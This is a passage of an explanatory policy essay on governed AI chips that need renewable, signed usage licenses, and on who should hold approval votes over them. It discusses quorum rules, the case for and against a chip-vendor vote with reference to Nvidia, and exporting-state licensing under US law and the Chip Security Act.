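# Who should hold approval votes over AI chip licenses

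## What is a usage license for an AI chip, and what does it mean to hold a vote over it?

An AI accelerator is a chip that specializes in the arithmetic behind training and running AI models. AI companies buy these chips in very large numbers, and once a chip has been delivered, the seller and the seller's government have little control over how it is used. Some proposals for governing AI would change this with governed accelerators, which are chips that check for a valid usage license before doing some or all of their work. The license is a digitally signed permission that expires, so someone has to keep renewing it. Whoever does so has power over the chip wherever it is. This could be the company that designs the chip, the state that exports it, the state where it runs, an international agency, or several of these acting together.

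O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy data and algorithms, while chips are physical objects that come from a few companies, most of them in the United States and allied countries. Governments already take advantage of this through export controls, which act at the border. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these controls assume a government can check who uses a chip after the sale, and for what, but provide no way to do so.

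A usage license is data that a chip reads repeatedly for as long as it runs. It is easily confused with an export license, which is a government's legal permission for a seller to send a chip out of the country. A chip can be exported legally and still sit idle because its usage license has lapsed, or be smuggled and still work because its owner keeps getting renewals.

### The license cycle

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents the most detailed public design. It proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called "security blocks", among the chip's ordinary logic. Each block does a minor but indispensable job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing it when it has no current authorization. If enough blocks stop, the results of the whole computation are wrong, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic beside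 them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common data-center accelerator.

Every block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its "usage allowance" to zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use, and sends it out of the chip. In practice the chip's owner would pass it on.
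3. The nonce reaches an approver, meaning a body whose signature counts toward a license. If the approver is willing to allow more use, it signs a license that is valid for that nonce alone and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature. If it is genuine, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
5. Each operation that the block performs takes one off the allowance. At zero the block stops, and the owner needs another license.

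The signature in steps 3 and 4 relies on a pair of matching numbers. The approver keeps one of them, the private key, secret and uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone who has the other number, the public key, can check that the signature came from the private key, but cannot produce such a signature. The chip carries only the public key, so an owner who takes the chip apart finds no secret that would help to forge a license. (Petrie fixes the public keys in the circuit at manufacture, which makes it hard to change the approvers later.)

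The nonce prevents a simpler kind of cheating. Without it, an owner could record one good license and feed it to the chip forever. Petrie works out the odds of a lucky repeat for a million chips with a thousand blocks each, at two licenses a day per block for five years. That comes to about 3.65 trillion licenses, and the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one of the old ones is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>. (Petrie gives 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, from a count of licenses that is ten times too high; the risk is negligible either way.)

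O'Gara and colleagues describe another design, in which the license identifies the one chip it is for and carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any serial number lower than the last one it accepted. Depending on the design, the meter might count clock cycles, energy or memory transfers. Ansari cites a scheme from the research organization RAND in which a chip without a license drops to 1% of its performance instead of stopping. If a network failure keeps a new license from arriving, the chip uses up its current one just as it would after a refusal, so Petrie suggests licenses that last for days.

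### Why revocation means refusing to renew

A chip that must keep renewing its permission to run will stop when the renewals stop, so its owner can't keep it running by blocking a signal. If an authority had to send a stop command instead, an owner who was breaking an agreement would have a reason to block it, and the owner controls the cables. Stop commands work well in refineries and chemical plants because the operator wants them to get through, and Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that emergency shutdown systems are standard there. Petrie objects that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip in an unknown location, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, go further and call expiry the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, since the owner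 could block any signal telling the chip to stop.

With an expiring license, blocking messages gets the owner nothing. Silence stops the chip.

A refusal takes effect only when the chip has used up the allowance it already has. That might take half a day if the approver issues two small licenses a day, as in Petrie's calculation, or a month if it issues one a month. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right size open, because smaller licenses mean more frequent renewals for honest owners too. In Petrie's design, the allowance counts operations, not hours, so an owner who expected a refusal could presumably leave chips switched on but idle and save the allowance for later. Small licenses would limit how much an owner could save this way, and a power cut would erase whatever was saved.

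### All use, or only large training runs

How much power a vote over a license carries depends on what the license covers. Petrie and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the chip needs a license only for particular work, such as a very large training run, and an authority grants it to developers who have passed some kind of audit. Other work needs no license. In the second, the chip needs a license for any use, so it can't run at all without one. An approver who refuses a license in the first case delays a developer's next large model. In the second, the same refusal also stops any weather simulations or hospital image analysis that run on the same chips.

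Petrie and colleagues suggest softening the second kind with a baseline ruleset, a limited set of computations that the chip would always allow, even without a license. They compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset might allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or particular programs that the authorities have signed as safe. But nobody could reliably force owners to update it afterwards, so a loophole could stay open for the life of the chip.

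The kind of license that is possible also depends on the chip's hardware. Petrie's security blocks, in their basic form, count operations but cannot tell what the operations are for, so they can support little beyond a license for all use. Petrie lists licenses for specific models or workloads as future work. To license only large training runs, a chip needs something like a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), the design that Petrie and colleagues propose, in which a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. That processor would also have to exchange records with its counterparts on other chips, since a large training run is spread over thousands of them. The simplest hardware therefore supports mainly the license that covers all use, which is the kind states would find hardest to let someone else control.

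### Quorums, and who can stop what

The license cycle can have more than one approver. A chip could store several public keys and count how many valid signatures a license carries. Or the approvers could split one private key into shares, so that a set number of them must cooperate to produce a signature, which the chip would check as before. Either way, this creates a quorum, or "k of n" rule, under which a license is valid once any k of the n approvers approve it.

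Petrie introduces quorums mainly as a defense against theft, since a thief with only one of the keys cannot make licenses. Petrie and colleagues also see a political use, in which governments are the signers and a license requires signatures from any one of them, a majority, or all.

The rule for issuing a license also fixes the rule for revoking it. Renewal fails when fewer than k approvers sign, which means that at most k − 1 sign. The rest, at least n − (k − 1) of them, have refused. So the smallest group that can revoke a license by refusing to renew it, the smallest blocking group, has n − k + 1 members. With three approvers there are three possible rules:

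| Rule | Signatures needed to issue | Refusals needed to revoke | Each approver's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | Sufficient |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | Necessary |

A vote is sufficient if its holder can issue a license by signing alone. It is necessary if no license can be issued without the holder's signature, which in effect gives the holder a veto. If there is only one approver, that approver's vote is both sufficient and necessary.

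The two middle columns always add up to n + 1, so every step that makes a license harder to issue makes it easier to revoke. This makes a phrase like "all three governments must agree" ambiguous. It could mean a three-of-three rule, where all three must agree to let the chip run, or a one-of-three rule, where all three must agree to stop it. These rules have opposite effects, so confusing them when negotiating a treaty would defeat its purpose.

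Real rules can treat approvers differently. Suppose a license needs signatures from A and from either B or C. A's vote is necessary, so A can block the license alone. Neither B's vote nor C's is necessary, so they can block it only if both refuse. No single vote is sufficient to issue the license.

Someone who steals k of the n keys can license any chip, and someone who destroys n − k + 1 keys, along with their backups, permanently disables every chip. Raising k therefore makes theft harder but sabotage easier. Petrie separately proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places to guard against sabotage.

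### Verification strength and sovereignty

Who should have a necessary vote, a sufficient vote or no vote depends on the license's purpose. If its purpose is to enforce an agreement between states, two things matter most.

Verification strength is how reliably the approvers refuse licenses to chips that break the agreement, and how sure other states can be that nobody has licensed a chip in secret. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the flexHEG idea, argues that governments' ability to impose safety rules depends on their ability to give assurance that no credible effort could flout those rules.

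Under a one-of-three rule, any approver can license its own chips without the other two finding out, whereas under a three-of-three rule a secret license would need all three to sign. Petrie and colleagues note that it is simple to prove that a license exists, because the license is its own proof, but much harder to prove that none does. They would like states to be able to prove that no license exists, since this would show that a chip is dormant even where inspectors can't go. An approver whose signature is required can largely confirm this for itself, because no license can exist if it never signed and its key is safe. Everyone else has to trust that approver's statement that it never signed.

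The other is sovereignty, used here in the narrow sense of the hosting state's ability to decide what the chips on its territory do and to keep them running when others object. A sufficient vote fully secures the ability to keep them running, because the state's approval alone is enough to license them. A necessary vote does not help with this, since a state with a veto can block licenses it opposes but cannot make anyone else sign. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject.

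The two conflict directly. If a hosting state can keep its chips running without anyone else's approval, the agreement binds it only as long as it chooses to comply. Otherwise, somebody abroad may be able to switch off part of its economy. A narrow license or a generous baseline ruleset lowers the stakes but doesn't remove the conflict.

Both measures also assume that the chip resists tampering. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to stop a non-state group with perhaps a billion dollars from secretly unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie's "ambitious threat model" is a nation-state that openly attacks chips in its own possession. A hosting state that has just lost a vote over its own data centers fits this second model, and if it is angry enough to take the chips apart, the vote is enforceable only to the extent that the chips withstand the attack.

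### How far the technology has got

In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Ansari rated embedded off-switches as requiring R&D, along with cryptographic licensing that could withstand a hostile state. Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs, where several parties must sign before a run begins, is rated speculative, and Ansari found no prototype of it. Ansari's open questions are how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, how much delay the approvals would add, and how to choose the signatories.

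That rating probably reflects chips and institutions more than mathematics. Schemes that require several signatures are routine in other fields, such as the custody of cryptocurrency. Similar licenses controlled by a single key also exist. Intel sells some processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a digital license, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a deployed example. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need an "operating license". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them.

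Prototypes have appeared since Ansari's survey, but none involves a quorum. The closest to a working license check is *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), which puts a gate in front of a small accelerator on a programmable chip so that it runs only jobs that a separate authority has approved, each of them once. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones. This is good evidence that hardware can enforce approvals exactly and with little loss of speed, but weak evidence about treaties. A single authority shares one secret key with the gate, and the paper leaves physical attacks out of scope, whereas a hosting state would have physical access to the board. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, develops a kill switch for two graphics processors as far as a circuit design, again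 with a single key. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) still describes the enforcement side of the field as largely policy proposals, and it tests its own method of slowing a chip in simulation.

Oxford AIGI's profile page *James Petrie* lists hardware-level off-switches for AI accelerators among Petrie's current projects at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Large chip companies may not adopt them. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects kill switches in its chips as single points of failure. Even for willing companies, Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would then need 4 more years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, if a firm started at the end of 2026, its chips would be widespread enough sometime between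 2032 and 2034.

So there is time to decide who should sign, and the engineers have mostly left that decision to others. Petrie puts it out of scope in a footnote that names domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible authorizers. O'Gara and colleagues call issuing licenses primarily a policy question, though they say engineers could contribute systems that let several parties issue them together. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how people affected by an AI agent might vote on its computing budget. It describes whoever holds the signing key as the governing authority, and lists a group of stakeholder representatives, a regulator and an escrow agent as possible holders without choosing among them. The question is unsettled in policy too. Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License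 to Kill AI?* that American lawmakers want AI kill switches, but that who would activate them remains "dangerously unclear".

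## Should the chip vendor hold a vote?

A vendor, the company that designs and sells a chip, already decides what firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) the chip will start up with. When an Nvidia H100 powers on, it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature and rejects versions older than a stored minimum, so an owner can't go back to firmware with a known security flaw. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, infers this from Nvidia's product brief. Vendors can also give each chip a private key for signing reports about itself, and keep the list of matching public keys.

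A vendor that wanted to issue usage licenses would therefore already have most of the mechanisms it needs, and it might also have some relevant experience. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products in 2021, and Petrie thinks a license check would probably be simpler than those restrictions because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

### How a vendor could issue licenses

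Intel On Demand, which sells licenses to unlock processor features, is the clearest case of a vendor acting as the only approver. It shows that a vendor can run a licensing system, but it offers little evidence about whether a vendor would refuse a large customer. Intel has no reason to turn down anyone who pays, and the customer's processor works even without the license.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND applied the idea to AI governance in January 2024, calling it "offline licensing". When a license runs out, the chip undergoes what O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues call a "throttling action", which can limit one capability, such as memory transfers, or all of them. If chips fell back to 1% of their performance, the figure Ansari cites, a smuggled cluster of 100,000 would do the work of 1,000 unthrottled chips, which is enough for testing and light jobs but of little use for training a leading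 model.

According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the RAND paper's subtitle refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from two export-control categories. This suggests a bargain in which the vendor can sell into a market otherwise closed to it, and in return someone can withdraw the chips' permission to run. RAND's scheme doesn't depend on who holds that power. O'Gara and colleagues allow for licensing under national regulation or "corporate policies", and note that vendors might want similar tools for their own purposes. For instance, some customers have breached Nvidia's terms of service by buying its cheaper gaming chips in bulk to train AI.

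Petrie's firmware design followed in April 2024 and was meant to be the quickest possible version. It needs only a firmware update to chips that already have the security features listed in the H100's brief, with no new hardware. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. The licenses are serial-numbered. Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second would use up in six to eight days.

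The chip has to record which licenses it has used, which is awkward on existing hardware. Petrie suggests eFuses, which a chip can burn only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burned one, a chip with 50 spare fuses and a five-year life would need licenses lasting more than a month, and a refusal could take that long to have any effect. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request new authorization every time it starts, which is closer to the nonce scheme in the later off-switch design.

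Petrie leaves the choice of regulator open but says it should "probably not" be the chipmaker, which might approve too readily to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. In this design, the owner applies to the regulator, the regulator signs the license, and the vendor's servers deliver it, so the vendor could still hold licenses back. But Petrie also lets owners apply by email or a web portal. If the regulator returned licenses the same way, owners wouldn't need the vendor's servers, and the vendor couldn't block a license by refusing to deliver it.

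Petrie thought that, in the best case, new and existing chips could have had the firmware by the spring of 2025, but this didn't happen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) kept the firmware approach but with a modest aim. Chips would periodically confirm to a "trusted authority" that nobody had tampered with them. This would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but wouldn't replace export controls. Petrie moved on to the hardware off-switches.

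### The case for a vendor vote

Speed is the best argument for giving the chip vendor a vote. Petrie could not confidently estimate the development time because the relevant details are not public. The vendor has those details, as well as the servers, the list of device keys and the staff who fix the firmware when someone breaks it. A government agency starting from nothing would have to hire or borrow all of this.

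However, these are reasons to have the vendor do the work, and Petrie's division of labor gets the same benefits without giving the vendor a say. A better argument for a vote is that a company with customers in many countries loses business if it looks arbitrary or partisan, so it might be slower than a government to cut off a foreign hospital or university in a diplomatic quarrel. The strength of this argument depends on whether the company can refuse its own government, and on whether wanting to keep customers would stop it from ever denying a license.

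### Sales, orders from home, and a single key

Nvidia's recent troubles bear on both points. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from the Senate Banking Committee about advanced chips reaching China. In the opening statements (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

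The evidence for those accusations is mixed. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents found $3.2 billion worth of projects tied to restricted Nvidia processors. That total includes investments that were only planned, and the article notes that there had been no legal finding of export violations against Huang. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified at least two customers in the United States with Chinese owners. This evidence doesn't prove that Nvidia deliberately ignored sales to the wrong buyers, but it suggests that a company whose income depends on selling chips is a poor final check on who gets them.

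Even a conscientious vendor would also have limited knowledge of who uses its chips. Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A license in Petrie's format identifies the chip but not who is renting time on it from another country. The vendor would have to get that information from the cloud provider, which has an incentive to keep the customer.

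Nvidia seems to have little room to refuse its own government. In November 2026 its board reinstated Huang less than two weeks after he had resigned during a national-security controversy. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board cited input from the US government as a reason it was confident he posed no security risk. If the government's opinion matters that much in choosing the chief executive, it would probably matter in a dispute over licenses too. A hosting state would be sensible to treat a refusal from Nvidia as nearly equivalent to an order from Washington.

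The last objection applies to any lone approver, since a thief needs to steal only one key. Firmware licensing adds a second such key, because someone with the vendor's firmware key could make chips skip the license check. Petrie points out that an attacker wouldn't have to steal that key if an employee could slip a back door into a genuine release.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia says it doesn't want this power. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post against kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that two people accused of smuggling chips were arrested the same week, while the White House was considering chip tracking. The bill then before Congress would have required location checks but no kill switch, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported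 Chips* (2025). Reber was arguing against a further step that some critics of the bill also expected.

Reber argues that a permanent remote control is a flaw, whoever it is meant for, and that hackers will find it. When researchers discovered the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and companies hurried to remove them, and it would be strange to start adding flaws by law. Nvidia's chips also run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

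The historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications, but a "key escrow" system let the government decrypt them. Researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system, and users lost confidence in it.

Clipper is a weaker comparison than it seems, because its escrowed keys gave access to people's communications, whereas the key behind a usage license cannot be used to read anything. Someone who stole the license key could make unlicensed chips run, which would undermine an agreement but would not affect honest owners. To stop honest owners' chips, an attacker would have to destroy the key or keep new licenses from arriving. Reber's worry is fair in that case, since an attack on one company's license servers could idle customers' chips worldwide.

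The think tank CNAS (2024) had already responded to the Clipper comparison in December 2024. It agreed that Clipper was a bad design but cited Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a good design of the same broad type. The module allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run, which helps deter theft. This shows that hardware restrictions can be secure and popular. But it doesn't really answer the parking brake analogy, because Apple's module mostly protects the owner from other people, and a license check has to work even when the owner objects.

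A hospital scanner with its own processor would keep working if chip licenses lapsed, because proposals for offline licensing cover only high-end data-center chips, which O'Gara and colleagues put at less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023. A hospital that rents computing from a data center could still lose access to it.

The remaining concern is the single point of failure, which a quorum is meant to remove. Petrie's firmware paper already suggested a quorum of perhaps two thirds of the approved regulators. If that works, Reber's objection is much stronger against a vendor-only rule than against licensing itself. Nvidia's firmware key is already a single point of control, and the company has not proposed to give it up.

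### The H20 inquiry and Nvidia's position since

On July 31, 2025, a few days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20. Nvidia had made the chip for the Chinese market to fit American export limits. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied having any back doors in its chips. The regulator does not appear to have published a finding, but over the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

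By November 2026 Nvidia was describing itself in filings as effectively frozen out of China's data-center market. It blamed American export controls and licensing restrictions, so the inquiry was at most part of the reason. The projects in the Reuters review also show that many Chinese buyers still wanted the chips. But the episode does show how easily the suspicion arises, since nobody had demonstrated a remote control in the H20. If Nvidia signed a license for every chip each week, it would openly have the kind of control that the regulator had only alleged.

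Nvidia has since accepted some tracking. In December 2025 it announced opt-in location software for data centers, later known as Fleet Intelligence, which could not disable chips remotely, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced a wider compliance program. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the software will become mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, and that the Commerce Department uses the software's records in audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about the number O'Gara and colleagues gave for one leading developer's training runs.

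In 2025 Reber defended software tools by arguing that customers controlled them and consented to them. These cloud companies must now consent if they want to do business. Nvidia has not publicly dropped its objection to switching chips off, and it wants Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern. It may soon have to take a position on licenses as well. Representative Bill Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licenses to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) lists three other chip measures that could go into the annual defense bill.

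### Influence without a vote

A chip vendor with no vote still has power over approvals, because whoever designs a chip determines which keys it accepts. Suppose three governments agree on a two-of-three rule and Nvidia builds it into firmware without holding any of the three keys. The chips will apply the rule correctly as long as they run that firmware. But in Petrie's design, the approver's public key is stored in the firmware, and the chip accepts any newer firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia could release a version that adds a fourth key, requires only one signature, or skips the check, so in practice either two governments or Nvidia alone could approve a license.

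So the vendor can approve chip use on its own, even though no treaty gives it a vote. If Nvidia released firmware that let chips run without a valid license, an owner whose license was about to lapse would install it at once. Nvidia has no matching veto, because owners with a working version could decline to install firmware that rejected every license. Releasing the permissive firmware carelessly could do as much harm as releasing it deliberately, since any chip whose stored minimum version is low enough could use it indefinitely.

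If the check is in hardware, as in Petrie's later design, this power ends once the chip leaves the factory. Before that, the designer could still add an extra key, or weaken the random-number generator so that nonces repeat and old licenses work again. A dishonest vendor could also abuse the identity keys. A regulator who receives a signed report from a chip relies on the vendor's list to know that the chip is real, so the vendor could vouch for a fake.

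Open designs are a partial remedy. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source security processors, for the part of a flexHEG that supervises the AI chip. Anyone can search a published design for an extra key, but that doesn't show that the delivered chip matches the design. Firmware is fairly easy to check, because each approver can compile the published code and confirm that the result is identical to the file the vendor signed. Better still, the chip could require the approvers' signatures for new firmware as well as for licenses, which would remove the vendor's hidden vote.

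Audits help catch honest mistakes. Petrie wanted people with no ties to the manufacturers to review and attack the mechanism, because a manufacturer may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers than about making the mechanism secure. Petrie also proposed a bounty for anyone who privately reports a flaw, perhaps funded by the manufacturers, so that they would have a reason to get the design right the first time.

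Checking the hardware requires examining finished chips. Inspectors would pick chips at random, strip them down layer by layer and compare the circuits with the published design. If the vendor had altered every chip, one good inspection could reveal it. If it had altered one in a hundred, inspectors would need about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including a bad one, and for one in a thousand, about 3,000. Inspection destroys the chip, and it is hard to spot a small change among some 80 billion transistors. Inspectors should draw their sample from working data centers, since a vendor could keep the altered chips out of its own warehouse.

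### Vendors in rival states

All of this is harder with more than one vendor. O'Gara and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have begun designing their own chips. If only the vendor has a vote, a company that trains a model on its own chips licenses itself.

Because Nvidia is in the United States and Huawei is in China, the rule would split the world's chips into two pools, each with its own approver. American officials would have no more reason to trust Huawei to refuse a Chinese laboratory than Chinese officials have to trust Nvidia with the H20. Neither company could block the use of the other's chips, so a customer that Nvidia turned down could try Huawei. Nvidia would lose a sale each time it refused, and its rival might gain one.

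Huawei and Nvidia's shared dependence on a manufacturer may not be a reliable check on them. TSMC in Taiwan made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, but CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If that is true, TSMC either did not know who was buying the chips or did not stop the sales. In a more promising arrangement, both vendors' chips would accept approvals from the same outside approvers, and each side could inspect samples of the other's chips. Huawei and Nvidia would then supply chips under the agreement without holding votes.

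### How a vendor-only rule rates

A vendor-only rule provides only weak verification for an agreement between states. The vendor can secretly license any chip, it earns money from customers who want licenses, and no other state can confirm what it has signed. The rule works better against ordinary theft and smuggling, perhaps moderately well, because the vendor gains little from keeping stolen chips working and could start sooner than anyone else.

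Giving the vendor a vote rates very low on sovereignty for every hosting state except the vendor's own. A foreign state would have no vote, and its data centers would depend on a company that another government can give orders to. The vendor's home state would do much better, to the extent that it can compel the company to sign. A vendor can provide nearly everything useful it has to offer without holding a key, so it would be better for the vendor to build the mechanism and deliver the licenses, under inspection, and for somebody else to decide who gets them.

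## Should the exporting state hold a vote?

If the vendor shouldn't decide who gets usage licenses, the exporting state is an obvious alternative, because its law already controls who may buy the chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on export licenses.

American law still applies to a chip after it leaves the country. An owner may need a new license to resell it or move it to another country, and since November 19, 2026, the law has also covered whom the chip serves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. This applies even if the data center takes on those customers after the chips arrive.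 The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on), or about 760 H100s.

BIS has little power to enforce this on chips already abroad. Data centers that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which would stop them from getting more chips but leave their current ones running. Fines and prosecutions are also possible, but they are slow against a foreign company.

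With usage licenses, BIS could stop renewing. Instead of deciding once at the border, it would decide again every week or month for as long as the chip runs. The chips would also stop if an official neglected a renewal, whereas today they keep running if an official neglects a suspicious export.

### Proposals for exporter licensing

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would block the chip from operating without current firmware and, where required, a current operating license. Either the manufacturer or a regulator could renew the license. Early versions would be firmware updates for chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling, and would tie the operating license to the terms of the export license. A buyer found to have broken those terms would get no more renewals.

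CNAS presented this as a way to export more. It wanted the Commerce Department to offer "advance export market commitments", such as easier licensing for lower-risk customers in China, to reward companies that developed the security features. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* has a harsher version, which keeps the existing controls and extends them to more exports only if the chips are less secure. It lists offline licensing among the features that could enforce restrictions on a chip's location or user.

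A foreign buyer might worry most about the CNAS report's suggestion that chips could carry these mechanisms without anyone using them right away. A state could buy chips that need no license today and find that they need one next year. Owners of chips with Petrie's firmware design could refuse to install a stricter version, but CNAS's module could force them to update.

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) names the exporting state as the approver. It proposes "continuous affirmative licensing", run by BIS, for large clusters of chips that power the most dangerous AI models. Authorized servers would send regular renewals, and the chips would disable themselves if the renewals failed or if they detected that they were outside an approved area. The location check involves no vote, since a chip that misread its location would stop even if BIS wanted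 it to run. The proposal includes no appeal and no role for the hosting state, which is perhaps understandable in advice to an American president about keeping technology from adversaries.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing something much milder. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. By July, it was expected to be part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signaled his support on December 3. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported the next day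 that his was the last approval needed. The act was then on its way into the defense bill, which Congress passes every year, but it was not yet law.

The act would not create usage licenses. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) set out a full version of it in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for exported AI chips that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be a location check, in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server. It could also be a periodic audit at the data center or a reliable company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, so the chip itself need not report where it is.

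The June text specifies that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The text also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged, so this isn't a ban on such mechanisms. An American requirement for usage licenses would have to come from those powers or from another law, such as the bill Foster plans for 2027.

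The act has become weaker over time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that the original version gave Commerce 180 days to require the mechanisms, and that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so smugglers could prepare for them. The March text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires it only as far as Commerce recommends. The industry had complained that tracking might be infeasible, but according to Newsroom America, Foster told reporters that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it.

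Under the act, Commerce could choose to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported AI chip. The record would help a future approver, which would otherwise be signing licenses for chips it knows little about.

### Who is the exporter?

A typical advanced chip is designed by a company in California and made by TSMC in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments each control exports of something essential to the chip, so "the exporting state" could mean any of them.

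American law can treat the United States as the exporter of a chip that never enters the country, such as one shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, a chip made abroad can need an American export license if American technology, software or equipment went into making it. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule preserved the worldwide reach of this control over advanced chips.

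Taiwan also has a good claim, because the chips leave from its territory. The Dutch claim is less direct. The Netherlands can stop ASML from selling or servicing machines, which affects the chips a factory makes in the future, but it has no control over chips already sold, so a vote on usage licenses would give it a new power. CNAS names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as important parts of the supply chain, and observes that only a few countries would have to cooperate for all cutting-edge chips to have the mechanisms. That is a reason to ask these countries to help build a licensing system, and they might well ask for votes in return.

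The United States doesn't seem inclined to share authority over chip export licenses. The MATCH Act, which is moving through Congress with the Chip Security Act, would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Faisal reports that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

### Unanimity or national discretion

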